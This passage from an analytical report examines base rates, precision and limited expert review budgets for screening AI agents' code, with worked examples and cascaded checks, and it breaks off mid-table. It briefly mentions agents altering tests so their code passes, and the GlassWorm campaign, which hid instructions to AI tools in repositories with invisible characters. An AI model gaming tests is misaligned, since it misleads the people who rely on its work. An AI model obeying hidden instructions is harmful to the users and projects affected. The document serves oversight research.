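*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) applied a loose and a strict definition of bad code to the same 4,505 pull requests, all written by AI agents and merged into popular open-source projects. The loose definition counted any pull request where a later bug fix changed at least one of the same files within 30 days, which was 22.9% of them. The strict definition counted only those where the later change repaired something the pull request had introduced, as classified by a language model that had been checked against human judgements. This reduced the rate to 4.5%, a fifth of the loose one. The strict rate is probably a little too low in one respect, because it leaves out repairs made in other files or after the 30 days.

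Reverts are easier to recognise, since a developer who undoes a change usually says so in the description. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests in open-source projects for 90 days and found revert rates of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for the agent Devin and 11.5% for humans. Three other agents were close to the human rate. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel gives a much lower baseline of 1.7% for its largest repository. Part of the gap may come from Kraishan's method. He searched for revert messages among later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most, so he could have counted reverts of somebody else's changes to that file. The search also missed code that developers rewrote without a revert message.

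The choice of definition can change which agent looks worst. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data, but the highest rate of verified fixes, 5.5%, in the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Devin had the highest revert rate and a below-average rate of verified fixes. Both studies drew on the same public collection of pull requests but selected projects differently. Kraishan found no general disadvantage for agents compared with humans, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix compared with human changes in the same repositories. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that measurement choices determine such conclusions. It reviews a study in which agents' code disappeared about as fast as human code but was corrected at about 1.5 times the rate.

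Neither study assigned tasks to agents at random, so an agent that gets easier work will look better. The pull requests in the studies also date from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents are several generations newer.

Production incidents are much rarer. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) counted 305 severe incidents across 181,052 changes at one Meta organisation between July and October 2023, a rate of 0.17%. The labels are unusually good because experts at Meta trace each incident to the change that caused it. Most of this code predates AI agents, but *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) still put the rate at Meta at about 0.2%.

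At that rate, even a useful risk score produces mostly false alarms. The best model that Abreu and colleagues tested caught 42.3% of incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of changes. That is 129 incidents among about 18,100 flagged changes, or about one in 140 (a precision of about 0.7%).

Amazon's streaming service appears to have a far higher rate. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) used 149 changes that had caused incidents at Prime Video and 2,831 that had not, and describes this ratio of 1 to 19 as the natural one. The rate is about 30 times Meta's, probably because the two companies differ in what they record as an incident and in which changes were counted, rather than because Prime Video's engineers cause outages that much more often.

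Rates of security flaws differ most between constructed tests and real code. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models programming tasks on which a security mistake was possible. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that about 44% of the tasks produced a detectable flaw when the instructions didn't mention security, and that even the best model failed 32%. Kraishan searched the added lines of real pull requests for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones.

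These figures are compatible because many ordinary changes give no chance to make the mistakes that Veracode tested, and a pattern search misses flaws that depend on context. A pattern search also flags harmless code. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count for that class of flaw about 150-fold. The size of a change also matters. Pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a rate of 9.5%, but they were about eight times as long as those of the other groups.

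The rate of malicious contributions is harder to estimate. Vercel mentions GlassWorm, a campaign that used invisible characters to smuggle instructions to AI tools into more than 151 code repositories. We can't calculate a base rate for Bayes' rule from the number of affected repositories without knowing how many contributions there were in total. An attacker can also send nothing for a year and then a hundred contributions in a day, so a past average would be a weak guide to the future rate.

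AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks, for example by altering a test so that their code passes. Researchers can build tasks that encourage cheating and measure how often an agent does it, but this doesn't give the base rate in ordinary work, which also depends on how often ordinary tasks encourage cheating. Constructed tasks are still a good way to measure a check's recall, because the researchers know which outputs are bad.

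The next table shows how much an alarm's precision depends on the definition of bad code. The last column gives our example check's precision at each rate, assuming 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate throughout, although no real check would find all these things equally well.

| What counts as bad | Source | Sample | Rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bug fix by the same author within 7 days | He and colleagues | Real changes, one company | 45.5% | 94% |
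| Detectable security flaw | Trent, on Veracode | Constructed tasks | 44% | 93% |
| Later fix to the same file within 30 days | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Real changes by agents | 22.9% | 84% |
| Revert within 90 days | Kraishan | Real changes, by agent | 6.1–14.5% | 54–75% |
| Incident at Prime Video | *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* | Real changes | 5% | 49% |
| Verified fix within 30 days | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Real changes by agents | 4.5% | 46% |
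| Suspicious security pattern | Kraishan | Real changes by agents | 2.9% | 35% |
| Revert | Vercel | Real changes, one repository | 1.7% | 24% |
| Severe incident at Meta | Abreu and colleagues | Real changes | 0.17% | 3% |

A team that wants to prevent reverts could accept this check. For a team that wants to prevent outages, 97% of the alarms would be false, and with a fixed number of reviews the team might never reach the real alarms. All the rates from real code leave out bad changes that nobody noticed, whose number has to be estimated with separate methods.

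### Why a balanced test says little about precision

Developers often test detectors on a *balanced* set, with about as many bad examples as good ones, and report *accuracy*, the share of examples classified correctly. On such a set, our example check has an accuracy of 92.5% and a precision of 95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its accuracy rises to 95% but its precision drops to 1.8%. A check that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate at that base rate. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) calls accuracy the least suitable metric for this task.

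We can still measure recall and the false positive rate on a balanced set, then calculate precision for any base rate, if the examples resemble what the check will screen in use. Abreu and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing only their training data, to five harmless changes for each harmful one, and leaving the test data as they were.

A detector's published results can differ greatly from its performance in use. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) retested four detectors of that period on all the code of ten large open-source projects, including Linux and the Chromium browser. About 0.12% of the functions in the test set had a known vulnerability. For LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code, precision fell from 96% on its original test data to 1%. Recall rose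 from 84% to 90%, but the detector raised 114,629 false alarms.

Rarity explains most of this collapse but not all of it. LineVul's published figures imply that about a fifth of the original examples were vulnerable and that its false positive rate on the rest was about 1%. With those error rates and a base rate of 0.12%, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 10%. The further drop to 1% comes from the false positive rate, which rose to about 11% on the new code. When Chakraborty and colleagues examined false alarms by hand, they found that the models had often learned to react to particular words in the code. (They also report that the area under LineVul's ROC curve fell from 85% to 58%. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 11% implies an area of at least 80%.)

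Some of the functions counted as clean may contain unreported vulnerabilities, so the true precision could be somewhat higher. When trained on realistic proportions, LineVul learned to label everything clean, which gave it 99% accuracy and zero recall. When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and clean examples but tested on the realistic set, it had 99% recall and 11% precision.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran newer tools on 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects, where vulnerabilities occur at their natural rate. Most tools still raised mainly false alarms. CodeQL, a widely used rule-based analyser, was wrong in 86% of its warnings on C and C++ projects and 77% on Java projects. It raised 6,345 warnings on a single project, 4,827 of them because of one harmless coding habit.

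The share of false warnings varied widely among general coding agents that could explore the whole project. With Claude Code, 74% of warnings were false for C and C++ and 82% for Java. With Codex, the shares were 9% and 32%. Codex achieved this by raising very few warnings, 44 across all the projects, of which 35 were real. Its caution also meant that it missed more vulnerabilities. In a separate test on known Java vulnerabilities, Codex found 64% and Claude Code found 82%. Codex also did most of the labelling, including for its own warnings, though Li and colleagues checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% correct. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind both agents.

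## With a fixed number of reviews, where should the threshold go?

Claude Code found more vulnerabilities than Codex but raised more false alarms. Whether a team should prefer a detector like Claude Code or a more cautious one like Codex depends on how many warnings its experts have time to read. Any choice of threshold also depends on this, so the calculation has to include the review budget.

### Counting what the experts find

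Let N be the number of outputs in some period, B the number that experts can review, and p the base rate. The automated check has recall s and false positive rate f. The letter r now stands for reviewer recall. The check's pass rate combines the bad and good outputs that it passes on:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

The queue holds qN outputs, and spN of them are bad. If the queue is no longer than the budget, experts read all of it and recognise r × s × p × N bad outputs. If it is longer, they read only a share B/(qN). As long as the reading order has nothing to do with which outputs are bad, they also see that share of the bad ones. One formula covers both cases:

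expected finds = r × s × p × N × min(1, B/(qN))

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) use almost the same quantity to compare classifiers in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*. Their version leaves out reviewer recall and expresses finds as a share of all bad outputs.

When the queue overflows, N cancels and the formula simplifies to r × B × ps/q, where ps/q is the precision of the check. Reviewing at random would find r × B × p, so the lift is again recall divided by pass rate, s/q.

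Suppose AI agents produce 100,000 outputs in a week, 1 in 1,000 is bad, and experts can review 500. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at Tencent, reports that inspecting one alarm from a rule-based analyser takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that pace, 500 reviews take between 83 and 167 hours, a week's work for two to four people.

We can borrow error rates from the two-stage filter for agents' actions described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first stage flags 93.4% of bad outputs and 8.5% of good ones, and the two stages together flag 83% and 0.4%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the experts recognise every bad output they read (r = 1).

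| | Bad outputs in queue | Good outputs in queue | Queue | Finds from 500 reviews | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First stage alone | 93 | 8,492 | 8,585 | 5.4 | 11 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 483 | 83 | 172 |

The second stage misses ten bad outputs that the first had caught, but it also clears about 8,100 good outputs that would otherwise have taken up the experts' time. As a result, the experts find 15 times as many bad outputs as they would with the first stage alone.

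Because the budget has so little slack, the number of bad outputs found is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the two stages together passed on 0.8% of good outputs instead of 0.4%, the queue would grow to 882 and the experts would find 47 bad outputs instead of 83. Lower reviewer recall would reduce every figure in the second-to-last column by the same proportion. With a recall of two-thirds, for example, the experts would find 55 bad outputs instead of 83. The best design would stay the same unless recall differed between queues.

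### The best queue is as long as the budget

Suppose the check gives each output a score and we can move the threshold. At a low threshold, the queue overflows and the number of finds equals r × B × precision. By Bayes' rule, precision at a given base rate rises with the ratio s/f. On the ROC curve, this ratio is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to the point for the current threshold. If the curve is concave, it climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so the line gets steeper as we raise the threshold and move left. As long as the queue overflows, raising the threshold therefore increases both precision and the number of finds.

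Once the queue fits the budget, experts read all of it and finds equal r × s × p × N. Raising the threshold further can only lower recall. The number of finds therefore peaks where the queue is exactly as long as the budget:

qN = B

In the example, the published setting of the two stages nearly fills the budget of 500 reviews, with a queue of 483. A stricter setting that sent the experts 60% of bad outputs and 0.1% of good ones would shrink the queue to 160 and raise precision to 38%, but the experts would find only 60 bad outputs and have 340 reviews left over.

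A threshold that makes the queue exactly B outputs long selects the B outputs with the highest scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. The team can sort the week's outputs by score and read from the top until time runs out. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to choose a fixed number of a language model's answers for review, notes that only the order of the scores matters. Doubling or squaring positive scores doesn't change the selection. The scores also don't have to be *calibrated*. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the outputs with a score of 0.2 turn out to be bad. If several outputs tie at the cut-off, experts can pick among them at random.

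A check should therefore be judged by how many bad outputs it places among the top B. With 500 reviews for 100,000 outputs, that is the top 0.5%, but published figures usually describe much larger slices. *DRS-OSS* (2025), which presents an open-source tool for scoring the risk of code changes, reports that the riskiest 30% of changes contain 86.4% of the risky ones. In our example, reading that slice would take 30,000 reviews. The slice has an average lift of 2.9, but the figure doesn't show how many risky changes are near the very top.

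The area under the ROC curve has the same limitation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, plots two curves with equal areas. If the false positive rate must stay below 10%, one reaches a recall of 80% and the other only 50%.

Another common measure is the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which doesn't account for how many changes engineers have time to review. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* used it to choose among nine thresholds at Prime Video, and the chosen threshold had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. Those rates imply about 127 flagged changes out of 2,980. If engineers had time to check 300, a lower threshold might have caught more of the risky changes, and if they had time for only 50, a higher one would probably have been better.

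### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best order

The queue-equals-budget rule works with whatever score a team has. The best possible score follows from a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in the 1930s. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, the same kind of ratio as in Wald's sequential test, but with the bad outputs on top:

L = probability of the evidence if the output is bad ÷ its probability if the output is good

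By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the rule with the highest recall under a given limit on the false positive rate flags every output whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the false positive rate just reaches the limit.

The proof in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* starts with the likelihood-ratio rule that just reaches the limit and assigns penalties to its errors. Each missed bad output has a penalty of 1, and the penalty for a false alarm is set so that flagging and clearing an output exactly at the threshold have the same expected penalty. The rule then makes the choice with the lower expected penalty for every output, so no other rule has a lower average penalty. But a rule with higher recall and no more false alarms would have a lower average penalty, so no such rule can exist.

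A review budget is a slightly different limit, because bad outputs take up reviews as well as good ones. Fraiman and Fraiman prove that the best rule has the same form. The probability that a review finds a bad output (for r = 1) is

pL ÷ (pL + 1 − p)

which rises with L. The experts therefore do best if they begin with the highest likelihood ratio and continue downwards until the budget runs out. Ranking by likelihood ratio and ranking by the probability of being bad produce the same list.

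The lemma also explains why the best ROC curve is concave. If a coin toss decides which of any two thresholds applies to each output, the resulting rule lands, on average, on the straight line between their two points on the curve. The best rule with the same false positive rate has a true positive rate at least as high, so the curve never falls below that line.

*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) points out that the curve of an actual score can sag. The queue-equals-budget rule can then fail. Suppose a score depends heavily on the number of changed lines. The 500 highest-scoring outputs are all correct automatic renamings, while the next 500 contain 80 bad outputs. Experts who read the top 500 find nothing. If they read a random half of the top 1,000, they find 40 bad outputs on average, so a queue of twice the budget works better here. Moving the renamings to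 the bottom of the list works better still, because the experts then find all 80.

Medlock and Oppenheim (2020) prove in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* that if a score's ROC curve is concave, no other way of using the score does better than setting a threshold on it. They also give a procedure that turns a curve that isn't concave into the best one, without knowing how the scores of good and bad outputs are distributed. A team with enough labelled outputs can therefore check whether its ranking needs correcting. But bad outputs are rare, so the top of the curve is often estimated from few examples.

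Fraiman and Fraiman tested budget-based thresholds on credit card records from Taiwan, resampled so that 2% of clients defaulted. With capacity to review 600 of 10,000 clients, the budget-based threshold found about 60 of the 200 defaulters. The same type of model with its usual threshold found fewer than one, because it flagged almost nobody. The usual threshold made no sense for this task, so the 187-fold improvement over it is a poor measure of the method. Random reviews would have found 12 defaulters, so the lift over random review was about 5.

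They also found, on the same records, that choosing a model's settings to maximise the number of defaulters found within the budget gave better results than tuning the model for accuracy and then adjusting its threshold. A model trained for overall accuracy may rank the cases at the top of its list poorly, because those few cases hardly affect its accuracy.

### A different budget can favour a different design

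With 500 reviews a week, two stages are far better than one. The next table shows results for other budgets. In the last column, experts first review the outputs that both stages flagged, then those that only the first stage flagged, and use any remaining reviews on the rest.

| Reviews | Random | First stage alone | Both stages | Both stages, then first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 17 | 17 |
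| 500 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 83 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 22 | 83 | 85 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 87 | 83 | 93 |

Two stages can never yield more than 83 finds, because the other 17 bad outputs do not reach the queue. The first stage alone lets 93 through, but its queue is so long that experts need many reviews to benefit. The two designs break even at

B = 83 × 8,585/93.4 ≈ 7,630

Above about 7,630 reviews, the first stage alone finds more than the two stages together. A company that used to read nearly everything could therefore find less after adding a second stage, even though that stage would greatly help a company with only a few reviewers.

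The loss occurs only if experts ignore the outputs the second stage cleared. If they use its results to decide what to read first, as in the last column, they do at least as well as with either design at every budget in the table. The two stages then work as a coarse score with three levels. This is one advantage of a ranking over a series of yes-or-no decisions, and it requires only that the system record which stage cleared each output.

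### A different base rate can move the bottleneck

The next table keeps the budget at 500 and the error rates as they were, and varies only the base rate.

| Base rate | Bad outputs | Random | First stage alone | Both stages | Queue after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 338 | 1,226 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 83 | 483 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 401 |

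At a base rate of 1 in 100, the queue is more than twice as long as the budget, and 492 bad outputs that the filter caught go unread. The threshold is now too low. The earlier, stricter setting, with 60% recall and 0.1% false positives, would shorten the queue to 699 and raise the number of bad outputs found to 429. Even with a perfect ranking, experts could find at most 500 of the 1,000 bad outputs, because they can read only 500 outputs. Reducing the number missed any further would require more reviews or fewer bad outputs.

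When 1 in 100,000 outputs is bad, experts read the whole queue and have 99 reviews to spare. They find the week's one bad output about five times in six, and whether they find it depends entirely on the filter's recall. On average, they read more than 480 outputs for each bad one they find. They can lower the threshold until the queue reaches 500, but the extra reviews will seldom find a bad output.

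Between these two extremes, the number of bad outputs falls by a factor of 1,000, while the queue shrinks only to a third of its length. At base rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower, nearly everything in the queue is a false alarm, so its length barely depends on how many outputs are bad. A team that watched only the length of its queue would hardly notice if its agents became ten times safer, and could be slow to notice if they became less safe.

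### When the volume doubles

Suppose the agents now produce 200,000 outputs a week with the same base rate, so 200 are bad. If the threshold stays the same, the queue doubles to 965. Experts still read 500 outputs, of which 17% are bad as before, and find 86 bad ones. That is about as many as before, but it is only 43% of all the bad outputs, down from 83%. If unread outputs wait for a reviewer instead of going ahead, the backlog also grows by 465 every week.

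With a fixed budget, the threshold rises as the volume grows. Suppose the score can pick out the 320 outputs that would be flagged at the stricter setting, 120 of which are bad. Experts read these first and spend the other 180 reviews on the rest of the queue, where they find about 13 more bad outputs, for a total of 133. Ranking the queue this way recovers about half of what the fixed threshold lost, but the share of bad outputs found still falls to 66%. Keeping that share at 83% would take either about twice as many reviews or a better check.

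Like a fixed score, a threshold that flags a fixed percentage of outputs doesn't keep the number of reviews steady. Meta expresses its Diff Risk Score as a percentile, and Adams and colleagues describe thresholds such as P20, which only the safest 20% of changes meet. A percentile threshold keeps the flagged share constant if scores drift upwards overall, but when the number of changes doubles, so does the number flagged. To hold the workload steady, the flagged share would have to equal the review budget divided by the number of changes (B/N), recalculated whenever N varies.

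Sorting a week's outputs also assumes that they can wait until the end of the week, but an agent's action may need a decision within seconds. For such cases, Fraiman and Fraiman suggest keeping a running average of the share of recent outputs that the check has flagged. The system raises the threshold a little whenever this average exceeds the target and lowers it otherwise, without retraining the model. They leave open how well this works when conditions change quickly. If outputs are independent, a queue that averages 483 outputs a week will exceed 500 by chance in about one week out of five.

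### Harm and review time

So far, every bad output has counted the same and every review has taken equally long. Neither is true of code. If experts have a fixed number of hours, they should rank outputs by the harm that an hour of reading is likely to prevent:

value per hour = probability of being bad × harm × reviewer recall ÷ hours needed

Here are three invented outputs, with the harm measured in units of an ordinary bug and a reviewer recall of 1.

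| Output | Probability of being bad | Harm | Review time | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large restructuring | 20% | 1 | 60 minutes | 0.2 |
| Small bug fix | 5% | 1 | 5 minutes | 0.6 |
| Change to the login code | 2% | 50 | 30 minutes | 2.0 |

Ranking by probability alone would put these in the opposite order. But when we rank by probability times harm, calibration matters, because the probabilities have to be roughly right in absolute terms. Somebody also has to estimate the harm.

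Working down such a list can also leave time unused at the end, when the next output would take longer to review than the time left. Finding the best selection is then a *knapsack problem*, like packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. With hundreds of reviews, working down the list loses little value compared with the best selection, because the loss is never greater than the value of the first output that doesn't fit.

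Researchers have studied for years how to predict defects in code when review time is limited, which they call *effort-aware defect prediction*. They usually measure the share of defects a reviewer would find by working down a ranked list until they had read 20% of all the lines. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues applied this approach to individual code changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. Their model identified 35% of the changes that introduced defects, using 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

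*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) traces the 20% to a finding that about a fifth of the code contains most of the defects. Otherwise the figure is a convention, and *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) says there is "nothing magical" about it. Results at 20% are only a rough guide for a team that can read 0.5% of its outputs.

*Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024) compares ways of ranking code in 61 experiments, each with 16 learning algorithms. Some datasets consisted of changes and others of whole files or classes. The table shows averages when 20% of the lines are reviewed, and the number of false alarms before the first real defect.

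| Ranking | Defects found | False alarms before the first defect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a defect | 15.3% | 1.9 |
| Probability ÷ lines of code | 58.7% | 13.3 |
| The same, with a minimum probability | 60.5% | 14.2 |

Reading in random order would find about 20% of the defects, so ranking by probability alone did worse than chance. Large pieces of code are more likely to contain a defect, but they use up the budget quickly. Dividing the probability by size corrects this and nearly quadruples the number of defects found.

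The third row is a refinement by Guo and colleagues, who rescale all probabilities so that none is below 5%. They do this because when a model gives most of the code a probability close to zero, a tiny error can change the ranking a great deal. Code with an estimate of 2% scores twice as high as equally long code with an estimate of 1%, although no model is that precise. With bad outputs as rare as 1 in 1,000, a 5% floor would hide most real differences in risk, so the floor would have to be much lower.

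Reading the shortest pieces of code first is even simpler and needs no model. This method found 62.9% of the defects, about as many as the best trained models, but it produced an average of 21 false alarms at the start, which could discourage reviewers. The result also depends on measuring effort in lines of code. If every review takes a few minutes to understand what a change is for, a hundred tiny changes take longer than their line count suggests, and the advantage of short changes shrinks.

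The number of lines in a change is more useful for estimating review effort than risk. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, a model that used only measures of a change's size had an F1 score of 0.565, compared with 0.809 for one that used only measures of the code's structure. Removing the size measures from the full model made practically no difference.

Two studies differ on how well review effort can be predicted for AI agents' pull requests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,707 of them and defined the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort. The 20% that its model ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.96 for later pull requests and 0.83 for projects the model had not seen. Size alone reached 0.93 for later pull requests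 but only 0.65 for unseen projects. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found effort harder to predict, since it also depends on who is available, how urgent the project is and how a team works. Identifying the highest-effort pull requests is easier than predicting the effort for each one, which may explain part of the difference. Comments are only a proxy for time, so a team would do well to record how long its own reviews take.

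Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also consider whether a reviewer can correct an error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, they ranked 720 answers from a test set, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by risk, harm and ease of repair both filled the list almost entirely with wrong answers. But the list ranked by risk alone contained about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while the other contained about 102.

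Despite the gain, the second ranking left more of the severe errors unread, because Park and colleagues had rated those as hard to repair, and it put every overstated claim below the cut-off. Park and colleagues also gave no credit for rejecting a wrong answer without repairing it. A code reviewer can block a harmful change without knowing how to fix it, so the important factor for code is whether the reviewer will recognise the problem. Ranking by that factor carries a similar risk, because the subtlest problems would go to the bottom of the list.

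### Should the budget follow from the cost of misses?

It may seem wrong to treat the budget as given. If a single bad output can cost a company millions, it should pay for as many reviews as the danger warrants, and 500 may be far too few. On this view, the company should start from costs and review an output whenever

probability of being bad × harm × reviewer recall > cost of a review

Both approaches go down the same ranked list and differ only in where they stop. Every budget therefore implies a value for one more review, known in optimisation as a *Lagrange multiplier*. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), a statistical study of selection under a capacity limit, sets the multiplier at the level where the selected items exactly fill the capacity. Fraiman and Fraiman prove that a classifier with a capacity limit makes the same decisions as an unconstrained classifier that assumes a different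 base rate.

We can work out the price for our example by assuming that a review takes 15 minutes and an expert's time costs $100 an hour.

| Outputs that experts read | Reviews per bad output found | Cost per bad output found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both stages | 5.8 | $145 |
| Flagged by the first stage only | 779 | $19,500 |
| Cleared by the first stage | 13,851 | $346,000 |

If a bad output does $5,000 of damage on average, the company should review only the 483 outputs that both stages flag. At $50,000, it should review all 8,585 that the first stage flags. Whoever sets the budget should know that keeping it at 500 reviews makes sense only if a bad output does less than $19,500 of damage on average.

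However, a cost calculation that shows the team is too small can't add reviews within a week or a month. It also relies on uncertain estimates of the harm and the base rate, whereas a team knows roughly how many reviews it can do. Ranking the code and reviewing from the top until the budget runs out is therefore a sensible rule for the current week. The company should use the harm from misses to decide how many experts to train for the following year.

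The cost calculation can also show that a budget is too large. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewing the outputs that both stages flag costs about $12,000 per bad output found, and a team that kept reading to use up its 500 reviews would pay far more per bad output found in the last few. *Invidious Comparisons* limits both the number of items selected and the share of them that are false discoveries, and selection stops when either limit is reached. A review team could also set a minimum precision and spend the hours it saves on something else.

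## When is a cheap first check worth adding?

A review team has a budget of expert hours, which limits how many outputs it can read, and a computing budget, which limits how many it can examine with an expensive automated check. A cheap first check saves computing money, but it helps the experts only if it changes which outputs reach their queue. We therefore have to work out its value separately for each budget.

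### When the costly check can run on everything

Write c₁ and c₂ for the cost per output of the cheap and the costly check, and q₁ for the cheap check's pass rate. A cascade of the two costs c₁ + q₁c₂ per output, which is less than c₂ when

c₁ ÷ c₂ < 1 − q₁

The right-hand side is the share of costly checks that the cheap one avoids. If the cheap check costs a third as much as the costly one and sends 10% of outputs on to it, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the costly check on everything. If it sends on 70%, the cascade costs 103% as much, so the team would be better off without the cheap check.

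In this situation a first check can only lose catches, because the second check would otherwise have seen every output. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) provide figures for estimating that loss in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They took 90 patches (sets of edits meant to resolve a reported issue) that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the ordinary tests of a public benchmark, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests. Three of Anthropic's models, from the large Claude Opus 5.5 to the small Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

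| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 29 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 30 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 22 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 28 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 20 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
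| | High | 27 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Suppose a company uses Opus at medium effort as its costly check and Haiku at high effort, at about 8% of the price, as its cheap one. Take the earlier example of 100,000 outputs a week, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and assume that the error rates carry over. Opus alone would cost about $9,500 a week. Haiku would pass on about 11% of the outputs, so the cascade would cost about $1,900. But Haiku rejected only 22 of the 29 wrong patches that Opus rejected, so the cascade would flag 40 of the week's 100 bad outputs, compared with 53 for Opus alone. The cascade would save about $600 for each additional bad output it missed, so it isn't worth using if a missed bad output usually does more than $600 of damage.

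Running Opus on everything would also cost less than the 500 expert reviews, which come to $12,500 at the rates assumed earlier. Many companies can therefore afford to run the expensive check on every code change. A cheap first check is more useful for an agent's individual actions, because there are far more of them than code changes and the agent may have to wait for a decision on each one.

### When the costly check can cover only part

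Now suppose the money pays for the costly check on only a share g of outputs. If the team picks these at random, the costly check catches g × s₂ of all bad outputs, where s₂ is its recall. If a cheap check picks the same number instead, the cascade catches the bad outputs that both checks flag. Their share of all bad outputs is the *joint recall*, and the cascade does better when

joint recall ÷ s₂ > g

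The left-hand side is the share of problems the second check would catch that the first check passes on to it. An uninformative first score would pass on a share g of them, so any useful signal meets this condition.

The gain from a first check can be large. If g is 10% and the second check catches 80% of the bad outputs that reach it, selecting outputs at random finds 8% of all bad outputs. The best risk model at Meta ranked 42.3% of incident-causing changes among the riskiest 10% of changes. If the second check caught 80% of those too, the cascade would find 34% of incident-causing changes, about four times as many as random selection.

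If the cheap check passes on more outputs than the costly one can cover, the team examines a random part of them. To help, the cheap check must then keep a larger share of the bad outputs than q₁, the share of all outputs it passes on. Running it also leaves only enough money for the costly check on a share g − c₁/c₂ of outputs. With Haiku as the cheap check, this expense removes most of the benefit. A budget that would pay for Opus on 10% of outputs pays for Haiku on all of them and Opus on fewer than 2%. The cascade would then catch about 6% of bad outputs, against 5% for Opus alone on a random 10% of outputs. At this budget, a first check needs to cost far less than 8% as much as the second.

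### Checks that make the same mistakes

The joint recall depends on whether the two checks miss the same bad outputs. If they never do, their misses add up, and the cascade loses (1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) of the bad outputs. If one check's misses all lie within the other's, the cascade loses only what the weaker check misses by itself. The joint recall therefore lies between two bounds:

s₁ + s₂ − 1 ≤ joint recall ≤ the smaller of s₁ and s₂

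(If the lower bound is negative, zero takes its place.) False positive rates obey the same bounds.

As with the face detectors, a cascade loses less recall when its checks miss the same cases than when they miss cases independently, but the second check removes fewer false alarms when the checks raise the same ones. If two checks have recalls of 95% and 90%, their joint recall is 85.5% with independent errors and at most 90% with overlap. If their false positive rates are 10% and 5%, overlap can raise the joint rate from 0.5% to 5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, complete overlap would reduce precision from about 15% to under 2%.

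For the pair of Claude reviewers, the bounds allow between 1 and 27 joint catches among the 55 wrong patches. If their catches were independent, the expected number would be 14, but the actual number was 22. The two models caught many of the same patches and missed many of the same ones. In a separate analysis, Shen and colleagues found that differences between patches accounted for 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort accounted for only 5%.

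The overlap between the checks' false alarms matters more to the experts. The next table assumes that experts review 500 outputs a week, in no particular order, and recognise every bad one they see.

| Which outputs reach the queue | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Finds from 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Opus | 53 | 5,709 | 4.6 |
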